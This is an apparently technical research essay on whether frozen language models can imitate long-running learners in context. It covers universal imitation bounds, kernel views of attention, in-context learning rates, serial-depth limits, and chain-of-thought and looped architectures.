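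Even then, the guarantee is weak. When $p$ is already tiny, squaring it divides the bound by only about eight. For a demonstrator of 1,000 bits, $s$ is greater than $10^{1200}$, whereas the bound on passive prediction was 693 nats. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence on $w$ a weakness and suggest watching the demonstrator for a while first, which would usually raise its weight.

A small simulation went much better than the theorem would suggest. The demonstrator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, and the imitator chose among 531,441 candidates. The imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which included a client request. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

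### An agent's own actions are not evidence

An imitator that doesn't ask for help can still avoid the mistake of the five-lever imitator, which counted its own pulls as an expert's choices. In a starker example from Ortega and colleagues, one of two boxes holds a prize and the expert always opens the right one. An imitator that picks a box at random and counts the pick as the expert's becomes certain that it will win, though its true chance is one half.

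Pedro Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, builds the remedy into a universal imitator. Each program $p$ on its list generates a complete interaction, including both the actions and the world's responses. After $t$ rounds of action $a_k$ and response $o_k$, the program's weight is

$$w(p \mid h) \;\propto\; w(p)\prod_{k=1}^{t} \nu_p(o_k \mid h_k, a_k)$$

where $\nu_p$ is the probability that program $p$ gives to each response. The product has no factor for the probability of the agent's own actions. In the box example, picking a box leaves the odds at one half, and only opening it changes them. A demonstrator's actions do count, because they reach the agent as part of what it observes.

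This rule creates its own difficulty, because two programs may predict the same payouts for every lever but differ on which lever to pull. The agent can't distinguish them from the payouts or its own pulls, only by watching the demonstrator pull. What it learns by watching may not carry over to its own actions if it can tell watching from acting.

Ortega's solution is a coin toss. Whenever an action is due, chance decides whether the demonstrator supplies it or the agent must, and the agent settles how it would continue without knowing which. Suppose the agent has to act with probability $\rho$. Its expected error on that occasion counts towards the total for acting with weight $\rho$, and towards the total for watching with weight $1-\rho$. The earlier argument limits the total for watching to $\ln(1/w)$. The total for acting is therefore at most

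$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

For a source of 1,000 bits and a fair coin, this bound is again 693 nats. If the agent has to act nine times in ten, it is about 6,240 nats. For a deterministic demonstrator, the same expression limits the expected number of wrong actions. Here $w$ is the weight of a program for both the demonstrator and the world, which will usually be longer than a program for the demonstrator alone.

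Ortega shows that the agent can learn any computable rule for responding to prompts, even when prompts it has never seen keep arriving, so it can't succeed by memorising answers. The result requires that the coin not depend on what the demonstrator was about to do, and that the demonstrator keep supplying some of the actions. If the recordings end and the agent acts alone from then on, $\rho$ is one and the bound is infinite. Frozen models usually act alone after release, and neither Ortega's theorem nor that of Cohen and colleagues covers this situation.

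### Networks trained on random programs

A frozen network can in principle do this kind of Bayesian updating in its activations. Suppose its training sequences come from many sources, and source $\nu$ appears with frequency $w_\nu$. The mixture $\xi$ with those frequencies as its prior has the lowest possible average loss. A network that reached this loss would make the same predictions as the mixture, adjusting to each new source as its context filled up. If the sources were random programs, the prior would be close to Solomonoff's.

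Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They designed a programming language with seven instructions in which any string of instructions is a valid program. They ran random programs for up to 1,000 steps each and collected up to 256 symbols of output from each one. They trained five types of network, in three sizes, to predict the next symbol. Larger networks had lower regret, which is a network's loss minus the loss of a predictor given the source.

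It is hard to say how close these networks came to Solomonoff induction, because nobody can compute the ideal predictions. Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with a loose upper bound on the ideal predictor's error, based on the lengths of the programs after removing redundant instructions. Every type of network had a lower error than this bound, so they all learned a good deal, but they may not have been near the ideal.

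In a separate experiment, networks were trained on binary sequences in which the probability of each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. The best possible Bayesian predictor for these sequences is known, and the largest transformer and the largest LSTM (a recurrent network) matched it. This is the clearer evidence that a network with frozen weights can carry out Bayesian mixing, though over a much narrower class than all programs.

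Transformers trained on random programs also became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks they had not been trained on, such as reversing a string. But transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols did badly on sequences of 1,024, while LSTMs did much better. Grau-Moya and colleagues attributed this mainly to how transformers encode positions. This is a serious failure for a model that is supposed to keep learning, because in theory its errors should shrink as the record grows.

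Later work extended the method to natural data. Bloem passed random strings through randomly generated neural networks and trained transformers on the output. Without further training, the transformers predicted all six test datasets better than chance, and larger ones did better. A simple statistical model that predicts each character from up to five earlier ones still did better than the transformers on some of the datasets. When Bloem continued training the transformers on real data, they learned faster than models trained from scratch.

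Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, let a second network choose the programs and rewarded it for those whose output pushed the predictor further in the direction in which it had recently been learning. The predictor's loss on text, images and speech fell steadily with more computing power, at rates comparable to those from training on natural data, though it never trained on any. Cowsik and colleagues did use web text and DNA to choose the training settings. The predictor also learned new tasks in context. It improved much more slowly when the same programs were sampled from a fixed prior, so having every program available helps little unless the useful ones turn up often.

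All of these networks only approximate the mixture, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows how this weakens the guarantee. Suppose a network's total loss on a sequence exceeds the ideal mixture's by $\eta$ on average. Its extra prediction error, averaged over all sources, is then at most about $\eta$. For a particular source with weight $w$, the extra error can be as large as $\eta/w$, because a rare source contributes little to the average however badly the network does on it. For a source of 1,000 bits, $1/w$ is about $10^{301}$, so the bound is useless in practice.

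This matters particularly for learners, because complete records of someone improving over months or years are rare in ordinary text. A language model could therefore predict text almost perfectly on average and still imitate long-run learning badly. Li and Teng also show how to repair the guarantee for a neglected family of sources. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the training data comes from that family, the extra error within it is at most of the order of $\log(1/\lambda) + \eta/\lambda$, however rare the family was before. Algorithm distillation is the extreme case, since it trains only on learning histories.

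### What universality leaves out

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because some programs run forever without producing anything and there is no general way to identify them. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) notes that a computer can get closer and closer to the right weights by running more programs for longer, but it can't in general tell how close it is. Limiting the length and running time of the programs removes this problem, but the amount of work is still impossible, since there are more than $10^{301}$ strings of 1,000 bits to try.

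Ortega also cites a limit due to Shane Legg, that for any predictor a computer can run, there is a computable source it fails to predict. A predictor can succeed on every source whose program is at most $n$ bits long, but the length of the predictor's program must grow in proportion to $n$. This requirement is mild for a network with billions of weights, which has room for the code of a great many learning algorithms.

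Running time is a harder problem. The proof accounts for the length of the demonstrator's program but not the time needed to run it, so it doesn't address Byrnes's point that something has to carry out all of a learner's updates. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that the simplest way to copy a program of $s$ steps would need a network $s$ layers deep, although transformers can sometimes find shortcuts.

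## How much a frozen model can take in from its context

A frozen model that copies a learner needs enough room in its activations to hold whatever the learner would have recorded in its weights, and it has to use that information to make good predictions. For a transformer, lack of room is less of an obstacle than Byrnes's argument suggests.

### Lines and neighbours

A parametric method summarizes data with a fixed number of adjustable numbers. Fitting a straight line is parametric, because the result is always a slope and an intercept, whether there are ten data points or ten million. A nonparametric method has no such limit, so the function it fits can become more complicated as data accumulate. One such method predicts each new value by averaging the values of the nearest past examples, so it has to keep all of them.

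Suppose a commuter has recorded four journeys, which took 30 minutes when leaving at 7:00, 50 at 8:00, 40 at 9:00 and 25 at noon. The best-fitting straight line falls by 2.5 minutes per hour and predicts 37.5 minutes for a departure at 8:30. Averaging the two journeys nearest that time predicts 45 minutes. With thousands more journeys, a straight line would still miss the morning peak, while an average over neighbours could follow it closely.

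Whether a frozen model is parametric in this sense depends on how much its activations can store about the new task, not on whether its weights are fixed.

### Memories of fixed size

A recurrent network carries an internal state of fixed size from one token to the next. If the state has $B$ bits, it can take at most $2^B$ values. Two contexts that leave the network in the same state lead to the same behaviour from then on. The network can therefore end up with at most $2^B$ different behaviours as a result of what it learns from context, however long the context is and however many weights the network has.

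*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) applies this bound to copying text. If a model has $|S|$ possible states and must repeat a random string of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $D$, it fails with probability at least $1 - |S|/D^L$. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has 32,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits, so the state can hold about 2,050 such tokens.

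A network with enough memory to store its context won't necessarily learn to use it. In experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model needed. A string of 300 random letters contains only about 1,400 bits, so the size of the fixed-state model's memory probably wasn't the problem.

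A recurrent imitator would need a state of about 350,000 32-bit numbers to hold any possible setting of the Atari network's weights, which take up about 11 million bits. It might need less, because it only has to distinguish settings that training can reach and that lead to different play. The bound therefore rules out imitators with very small states, but it is consistent with Byrnes's concession that a large enough state could hold another learner's weights.

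### Attention as an average over past examples

A transformer's memory grows as it reads. In every layer, it stores a key vector and a value vector for each token. Later tokens use the key to find that token and then receive its value. GPT-3 has 96 layers and uses vectors of 12,288 numbers, so it stores about 2.4 million numbers per token, or 4.8 billion for a full context of 2,048 tokens.

These numbers contain much less information than their quantity suggests. The model computes all of them from the text, so they can't contain more information than the text does, and 2,048 tokens carry at most about 32,000 bits. Even a million tokens carry only about 15.6 million bits, too few for AlphaZero's weights. But a transformer doesn't need a copy of the learner's weights if its context contains everything the learner experienced. The context then contains all the information that went into the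 weights except the random starting settings, though using that information is difficult.

To use it, the current token produces a query vector $q$, which the attention layer compares with each stored key $k_i$. The layer's output is an average of the stored values $v_i$:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}\, v_i$$

This is called softmax attention. If the keys all have the same length, $q \cdot k_i$ equals $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert q - k_i \rVert^2$ plus a constant, and the constant cancels. Each example's share of the average then falls off with its distance from the query, along a bell curve. Statisticians have used this nonparametric method, called kernel averaging or the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, since 1964. The kernel is the rule that turns distances into shares.

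For the commuter's 8:30 departure, a bell curve with a width of one hour gives the four journeys shares of 16%, 42%, 42% and 0.1%, and the prediction is about 42.7 minutes. The transformer's weights determine only how it turns a departure time into a key, and so which journeys count as near. The journeys stay in the context, so the same weights work with four journeys or four thousand.

*Test-time regression* (2025) extends this view to other architectures, treating softmax attention and several kinds of recurrent layer as different ways of fitting a function to the context. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) describes softmax attention as fitting a kernel smoother and linear attention as fitting a linear model. Linear attention is a variant that needs less compute and leaves out the exponential, which lets it add each new example to a single matrix of fixed size. Because its state has a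 fixed size, the bound on copying applies to it.

### Theorems about learning in context

One attention layer can average the examples in its context, but a whole transformer can run standard statistical methods on them. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, worked out weights that do this for methods such as least squares, logistic regression and gradient descent on a small two-layer network, using roughly one or two layers per step of gradient descent. For linear regression with $d$ inputs, $N$ examples and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the error beyond the unavoidable noise is of order $d\sigma^2/N$, ignoring logarithms, which is the best possible rate. A single transformer can also choose between methods by fitting several of them to some of the examples and keeping whichever best predicts the rest.

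The proofs assume bounded data and replace softmax with a simpler function. Most of the methods are also parametric, so they don't show how well a transformer can learn a function whose form isn't fixed in advance.

Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners*, address that case. Each of their pretraining tasks is a different unknown function, and the model sees $n$ noisy examples of it before predicting one more. Training minimises the squared error of that prediction and involves no reward. With enough pretraining, the average squared error on a new function from the same family falls, up to a logarithmic factor, at the rate

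$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of inputs and $s$ measures how smooth the functions are. Roughly, $s = 1$ means their steepness is limited. The rate is minimax optimal, which means no method can guarantee a faster rate for every function in the family.

With $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, the exponent is −1/2, so 100 times as much data cuts the error tenfold. With 20 inputs, the exponent is −1/11, and halving the error takes $2^{11}$ = 2,048 times as much data. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality, and it affects every method. Kim and colleagues prove a faster rate for the case where most of the inputs hardly matter.

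Their model is a deep network that computes $N$ features of each input, followed by one linear attention layer that combines the examples. If it has trained on $T$ tasks, its error is at most of the order of

$$N^{-2s/d} + \frac{N \log N}{n} + \frac{N^2 \log N}{T}$$

The three terms are the errors from having too few features, too few examples in the context and too few pretraining tasks. To reach the optimal rate, $N$ has to grow as $n^{d/(2s+d)}$. For 10,000 examples with $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, this requires about 100 features and a million pretraining tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms.

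But the number of features is fixed once training ends. If we give the same model a million examples, the first term stays at about 0.01, although the optimal error is now about 0.001. Each of these transformers is a parametric learner with many parameters. The theorem describes a series of ever larger transformers, one for each context length, rather than a single frozen model that keeps improving.

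How much the transformer has to grow depends on the method it carries out. *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) uses attention as a kernel average. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (Ching, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) fits a polynomial to the examples near the query, using gradient descent inside the transformer. If the context becomes 100 times longer, again with $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, the construction by Kim and colleagues needs about 10 times more weights and 1,000 times more pretraining sequences. The one by Shen and colleagues needs 100 times more weights and 10,000 times more sequences. For Ching and colleagues, the number of weights grows only with the logarithm of the context length, and about 10 times more sequences are enough.

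Even so, their transformer needs different weights as the context grows, because its weights fix the size of the neighbourhood it uses. On inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the neighbourhood should be about 0.1 wide for 10,000 examples and 0.03 wide for a million. If the width stays at 0.1, the model will blur any finer detail, however many examples it sees. A transformer could in principle narrow its neighbourhood by producing larger queries as its context fills, but none of these theorems provides a single set of weights that is optimal at every context length.

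They also assume that training finds weights with nearly the lowest possible loss, which nobody has proved for ordinary training of such networks. Another assumption is that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. A learner's history breaks this assumption, since what a game player sees next depends on what it has just done. The construction by Ching and colleagues also passes the query back to all the earlier examples, which a standard language model can't do because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. They list next-token prediction on dependent data as future work.

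### Context as a temporary change of weights

We can also describe what context does without mentioning stored examples. In a transformer, each attention layer passes its output to a small network that begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix $W$. For the current token, let $a$ be the attention output without the context and $a'$ the output with it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that adding the context has the same effect as leaving it out and changing $W$ by

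$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

This works because $(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a'$. For example, if $W$ is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and the context moves the attention output from $a = (1, 0)$ to $a' = (1, 2)$, then $\Delta W$ has a 2 in its lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. The changed matrix $W + \Delta W$ turns (1, 0) into (1, 2).

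The computer never calculates this change, but the two descriptions give the same output. Dherin and colleagues found that the outputs agreed to about one part in a million in a ten-layer transformer. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) proved a version of the result that covers every position in the text and includes the normalisation steps of standard transformers. They tested it only on small transformers trained on linear regression.

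This result blurs Byrnes's distinction between learning in weights and learning in activations, at least for a single prediction. But the weight change is different for each token. In the small example, the same $\Delta W$ has no effect on a token whose attention output without context is (0, 1), though the context may well affect that token too. A learner's update, by contrast, changes one matrix for all later inputs and remains after the experience ends. Dherin and colleagues approximated a context's effect with a single lasting change that also worked on new queries, but only in a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression.

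The equivalence isn't evidence that a model has learned anything, because it also holds for meaningless prompts and for untrained networks with random weights. Dherin and colleagues also describe the implied weight changes as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this form follows largely from algebra. Their comparison with fine-tuning is more informative. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implied changes pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples.

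### Full contexts and rounded numbers

A real context has a maximum length. A context of a million tokens holds about 490 times as many examples as GPT-3's context of 2,048. At the optimal rate with $s = 1$, that increase cuts the error by a factor of 22 if there are two inputs, but by only 43% if there are 20. Once the context is full, the system has to discard something to take in anything new, so the transformer then has a fixed-size memory too, though a large one.

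A long context can also reduce the attention a model gives to the relevant example. The weights are fixed and transformers normalise their activations, so one key's score can exceed the others by only a limited amount. Suppose that the limit is 10 and all the irrelevant examples have equal scores. The one relevant example then gets at most $e^{10}/(e^{10} + 999)$, or 96%, of the attention in a context of 1,000 examples, but only about 2% in a context of a million. More layers may help by filtering the examples in stages, but a single layer with fixed weights can't stay equally selective at every length.

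Rounding can also limit how much a frozen model takes in. A counter in the standard 16-bit floating-point format gets stuck at 2,048 if it adds one at a time, because the format can't represent 2,049. A network that keeps running totals in that format would similarly stop learning from individual examples once the totals grew large enough. With 32 bits, the counter gets stuck at about 16.8 million.

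How much precision a transformer needs depends on the method. Jelassi and colleagues found that the number of bits needed for copying grows very slowly, as the logarithm of the logarithm of the text's length. The proof by Ching and colleagues allows weights as large as a constant times $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of examples. For 10,000 examples, $n^2$ is 100 million, while the largest number in the 16-bit format is 65,504. Precision is therefore a constraint on some of these constructions, though 32-bit numbers would be enough at this scale.

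### New functions and new concepts

These results establish that a frozen transformer can do task learning. The families of functions in the theorems are infinite, so a model can't succeed by recognising a task it has already seen. It has to work out the new function from the examples, and for a given length of context it can do so about as efficiently as any method. A model with frozen weights can therefore learn a new task from a long context, provided the task belongs to a family the model trained on.

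Open-ended learning also requires new concepts, and storing more examples doesn't create them. Suppose a task has 20 inputs but the answer depends on only one combination of them. A learner that discovers this combination reduces the problem to a single input, so halving its error takes 2.8 times as much data instead of 2,048 times as much. A kernel average that measures distance over all 20 inputs never gets this benefit, even if it stores every example.

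Pretraining can supply such combinations in advance. Kim and colleagues prove that a transformer with enough pretraining tasks can learn faster than the best method that starts without knowing the useful features. This fits Byrnes's view that a model's concepts are in its weights. Kim and colleagues also argue that in-context learning can't adapt its features to a new task, because the model isn't updated while in use. For functions that are rough in only a few places, their model therefore learns more slowly than an ordinary network trained on the task, which can concentrate its features in those places.

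I think they go too far in extending this limit to all meta-learning. Their model computes the features of each example separately and combines examples only in its last layer. Bai and colleagues constructed transformers that can train both layers of a small network in context, and training the lower layer changes the features. The guarantee for this case is weaker than for their simpler methods, but the construction shows that a model with frozen weights can build new features in its activations, at least on a small scale.

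A trained model would not necessarily do this. Wu, Wang and Yao (2025) prove in *Why In-Context Learning Models Are Good Few-Shot Learners?* that transformers can express several standard kinds of learner, but find that the one a model acquires is fitted to its training tasks and may not work well on different data. An imitator would therefore probably learn to build features in context only if doing so helped it predict the recordings. To keep learning as a mathematician does, it would also have to build later features out of earlier ones. This takes many steps in sequence, and none of these theorems covers it.

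## How many steps in sequence a frozen model can compute

A frozen model may be unable to work through a learner's history even when all of it is in context. When the deep Q network learns, each update starts from the weights the previous update produced. The millionth update can't begin until the previous 999,999 have finished, however many processors are available. The number of steps that must happen one after another is called serial depth, and a transformer has little of it.

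### Layers and updates

A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer can use information from all the earlier tokens at once, but information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. If layer 50 computes something while processing one token, layers 51 and up can use it when processing later tokens, but layer 10 can't. A longer context gives each layer more tokens to use but doesn't add layers.

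In a comment on Byrnes's post, davmre argued from this that a transformer with $D$ layers can carry out at most on the order of $D$ steps of gradient descent in one pass, however long its context. Learning means testing a hypothesis, adjusting it and testing again, so one pass can't reproduce many rounds of this. The commenter added that the limit comes from the architecture and would be the same for a transformer trained by reward.

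The constructions by Bai and colleagues, which need one or two layers per gradient step, are consistent with this estimate. At that rate, a model with 100 layers could perform 50 to 100 updates in one pass. A million updates would require one to two million layers.

One layer might perform several updates, however, so layers are an imprecise unit. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, break a network down into simple operations on one or two numbers, such as a single multiplication, and count the operations on the longest path from input to output. A sum of $n$ numbers adds only about $\log_2 n$ to the count, because a circuit can add many pairs at the same time, then add the results in pairs. Their upper bound for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, is 11,662 operations.

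Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with $D$ layers, vectors of $m$ numbers and a context of $S$ tokens:

$$\text{depth} \approx D\,\bigl(4\lceil \log_2 m\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr)$$

For GPT-3, this comes to about 8,100. Extending its context from 2,048 tokens to a million would raise the figure only to about 8,900. By a similar count, one update of the 2013 Atari network has a depth of roughly 100, so a pass of GPT-3 is about as deep as 80 updates. Counting layers, a coarser measure, gives much the same result.

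Neither count proves that a pass can't match the result of more updates than this, because some long sequences have shortcuts. The lever-learner's rule, $v \leftarrow v + \alpha(r - v)$, is an example. After $n$ pulls of a lever that paid $r_1, \dots, r_n$, its value is

$$v_n = \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{n} (1-\alpha)^{n-k}\, r_k$$

This is a weighted sum of the payouts, with recent ones counting for more. An attention layer can approximate it in one step, whether $n$ is ten or a million. More generally, if each update is a linear function of the weights, a computer can merge neighbouring updates in pairs, keep merging the results the same way, and combine a million updates in 20 rounds.

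So davmre's limit holds for a transformer that works through the updates one by one, but not for every learner. The deep Q network has no obvious shortcut, because each correction depends on the current weights through several nonlinear layers.

### Circuits of constant depth

Complexity theory formalizes the limit with the class TC⁰, which contains the problems that a certain kind of circuit can solve. These circuits have a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The gates include threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. Addition, multiplication and sorting are all in TC⁰.

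A single pass of a transformer falls within TC⁰ if the transformer has constant depth, polynomial width and logarithmic precision, meaning that the number of bits in each activation grows as the logarithm of the input's length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) cites proofs of this limit and proves a stricter one for transformers whose precision doesn't grow at all. They fall within AC⁰, a smaller class without threshold gates, and can't count when the input is long enough.

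*Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) later extended the limit to levels of precision far beyond anything practical. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that constant-depth transformers, even with polynomial width, stay within AC⁰ at constant precision and TC⁰ at growing precision.

These theorems describe what happens as inputs get longer while depth stays the same, so they don't set an exact limit on what a particular 100-layer model can do with a record of a million moves. They also rule out a task only if it lies outside TC⁰, and showing that it does usually requires an unproved assumption. Under such an assumption, *Let Me Think!* (2025) concludes that a transformer of bounded depth can't directly determine whether two points in a network are connected. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example closer to reinforcement learning. Under widely believed conjectures,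 shallow circuits can't solve the general problem of planning actions whose outcomes are partly random.

None of these papers proves that predicting a deep Q network's later play is outside TC⁰. It probably is, because the network learns through a long chain of dependent updates, but that argument relies on no one having found a shortcut.

### Writing out the steps

A model can compute more steps in sequence than it has layers by writing intermediate text, called a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so the first layer of that pass can use a result from the last layer of the previous one. With $D$ layers, $T$ tokens allow up to $T \times D$ layers of computation in sequence. For a model with 100 layers, that is up to a million for 10,000 tokens and 100 million for a million tokens.

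How much a transformer can compute depends on how many steps it writes. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), it gains little if the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. With that few steps, under the usual assumptions, it still can't determine whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. A number of steps proportional to the input's length helps more. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* shows that with $T$ written steps, a constant-depth transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ gates can.

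Blank tokens give a transformer more room to compute in parallel, but not more depth. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that adding enough of them lets a transformer with logarithmic precision express everything in TC⁰, but they don't take it beyond that class.

Since a circuit can compute a learner's updates, a frozen transformer that writes enough tokens can in principle run any learning algorithm, including the one that trains a deep Q network. The proof doesn't provide a practical method, because at one token per gate, a single update of the Atari network would take hundreds of billions of tokens.

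A better method would have to deal with how little information each token holds. With a vocabulary of 131,072 ($2^{17}$) entries, a token holds at most 17 bits, so writing out the Atari network's 11 million bits of weights after each of a million updates would take about 650 billion tokens.

An imitator might not have to write out the weights. Consider a linear learner that starts with zero weights $w$, predicts $w \cdot x$ for an input $x$, and after example $k$ adds $\alpha e_k x_k$ to its weights, where $e_k$ is the error it just made. Its prediction for a new input is then

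$$w \cdot x = \alpha \sum_k e_k\,(x_k \cdot x)$$

The past inputs are already in the context, so the imitator only has to write down the errors, which take about one token each. A linear attention layer can compute the sum.

In a deep network, every hidden unit needs its own error. The last hidden layer of the Atari network has 256 units, and each update uses 32 stored moves, so this method would take about 8,200 tokens per update for that layer alone.

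Byrnes's remark that 10,000 passes of written reasoning would make no difference is therefore hasty if it is about serial depth. In a 100-layer model, those passes contain a million layers in sequence. His scepticism is easier to defend on grounds of storage, since the text from those passes can hold only 170,000 bits in total, a small fraction of what the Atari network's weights hold.

### A model that has never seen linear algebra

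In the discussion under his post, Byrnes imagined training a language model on data with all the linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. He thought the model would approach the material "with fresh eyes" on every pass, because nothing it had worked out earlier would have changed its weights.

Another reader replied that the model could write explanations that its early layers can use. The stored activations for those explanations would then replace weight changes.

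Byrnes's description is only partly right, because a transformer reads the textbooks once and stores the keys and values, rather than rereading on every pass. At layer 60, a later token can look up what the model had computed about a chapter by layer 59. But the stored activations for chapter 1 stay the same after the model has read chapter 10, even if chapter 10 changes how chapter 1 should be understood. A human reader could reread chapter 1 and understand it differently. The early layers of a new pass also can't access what the later layers computed in previous passes.

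This matters most for concepts that build on one another. Suppose the model needs two layers to work out each new concept from the ones it builds on. A chain of 50 concepts would use all 100 layers and leave none for the problem itself. A model that learned the concepts in training could get from the word "eigenvector" to its meaning in a few layers and use the rest for the problem.

The reply is right that written notes can save layers. If the model writes that an eigenvector is a direction that a transformation stretches or shrinks without turning, later passes can start from that sentence. The model could also work through exercises and write down what it found. These notes would contain conclusions that may have taken many passes to reach, and later notes could build on them. A frozen model can therefore accumulate understanding to some extent.

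How far this can go depends on whether the new concepts fit into short notes. If each definition relies on two concepts from the level below and the model spells out every definition in full, a definition ten levels up contains $2^{10}$ = 1,024 basic concepts. The model can shorten its notes by using the new terms, but later passes must then use layers to look them up.

The model also has to write a good explanation of something it doesn't yet understand. Byrnes illustrates this with Grog, a man from 30,000 BC who gets a database of 1,000 textbooks and has to invent a cheaper laser sensor. A fact about pulsed lasers is useless to Grog until he knows what a laser is, and Byrnes thinks he would need years of study first. But Grog could start with the easiest book and take notes as he went. The reply is in effect that a frozen model could study the same way, so the remaining dispute is whether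 its notes would be good enough to replace the changes in Grog's brain.

### Loops and recurrent states

Some designs add serial depth without generating extra tokens. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces each token, so its depth is the depth of one loop multiplied by the number of loops. This structure is well suited to running gradient descent inside the model, because gradient descent also repeats one operation.

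*Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) proves that a looped transformer with linear attention can carry out multi-step gradient descent on a simple linear task. After $T$ loops, its error on a query $\alpha$ is at most

$$|\alpha|\,e^{-T/(2\kappa)}$$

The condition number $\kappa$ is one if the examples cover every direction equally, and it grows as their coverage becomes less even. Guaranteeing an error below 1% of $|\alpha|$ takes about 92 loops if $\kappa$ is 10, but about 92,000 if $\kappa$ is 10,000. So even a linear problem can need a very deep computation if the model solves it by plain gradient descent.

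A recurrent network's depth, the number of steps it can compute in sequence, grows with each token it reads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put this depth on the order of $(D + T)\log m$ for $T$ tokens, compared with $D(\log T + \log m)$ for a transformer. Over a million tokens, a recurrent network whose state can hold another learner's weights could update those weights a million times, with each update depending on the one before.

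But many modern recurrent layers, including linear attention, update their state by a linear rule. This lets a computer process a whole record in parallel during training by merging updates in pairs, which takes only 20 rounds for a million updates. It also makes the layers shallow, because their updates never require a long sequence of steps. A recurrent imitator of a deep Q network would probably need a nonlinear rule and so could not be trained in parallel this way.

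Another approach feeds the final activations of one pass into the next, in place of a token or alongside it. One of GPT-3's vectors holds about 197,000 bits at 16 bits per number, compared with 17 bits for a token. Fewer than 60 such vectors could hold the Atari network's weights. Sheffield and colleagues discuss a 2026 design called the full-bandwidth transformer, which can carry these activations through an entire context. In principle, it could overcome both the limited depth of each pass and the limited information in each token.

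Models in use don't appear to have gone far in this direction. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with a chain of thought whose depth exceeds 17,000 on their measure, although Kimi-K3, which uses recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNets, has more depth per layer than standard transformers. Depth has grown slowly in recent years. Sheffield and colleagues also report that OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. By the count used earlier, a million updates of the Atari network have a depth of about 100 million.

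### Finding the computation and paying for it

Even if a network can represent a long learning process, imitation training may not find the weights for it. If training does find them, running the network may still take too much compute to be practical.

Researchers have proved that training succeeds for linear regression. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) proves that idealised training, with infinitely small steps, converges for a looped transformer on this task. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out that this looped transformer was no better than one that takes a single gradient step. It proves a stronger result: the trained model's loss can become very small if the number of loops grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of inputs. It also shows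 that transformers can learn to take several gradient steps by writing out intermediate results.

None of these results involve reward, so they support the view that training to predict can produce a multi-step learner. But they are still far from showing that a model can imitate a deep Q network. In linear regression, the same short procedure lowers the loss on every training task, and it doesn't have to build new concepts.

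A recording of Atari play reveals much less about the computation behind it. It shows moves and scores but no intermediate text, so the imitator gets no examples of how to write out an update. Human writing is more helpful because people write down proofs, notes and corrections. Schultz and colleagues showed that an imitator can copy a search when its training text spells out the steps. But people can't write down most of what changes in their brains as they come to understand a subject.

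Engineers could give the imitator a nonlinear recurrent state and let training determine how it uses that state, but they would lose the parallel training that makes transformers practical. One pass through a million-step record would take a million sequential steps, and the training signal would have to travel back through all of them.

The computation needed to run such an imitator depends mostly on how many passes each update takes. GPT-3 performs about 350 billion operations per token, two for each weight, while one update of the Atari network takes roughly 0.8 billion. An imitator of GPT-3's size that made one update per pass would therefore need about 450 times as much computation as the learner it copied. A company could easily afford that for a learner this small. But if the imitator had to write 8,200 tokens per update, it would need nearly four million times as much computation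 as the learner, and a million updates would fill about 8,000 contexts of a million tokens each.

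## Experiments on learning rules acquired from synthetic prediction tasks

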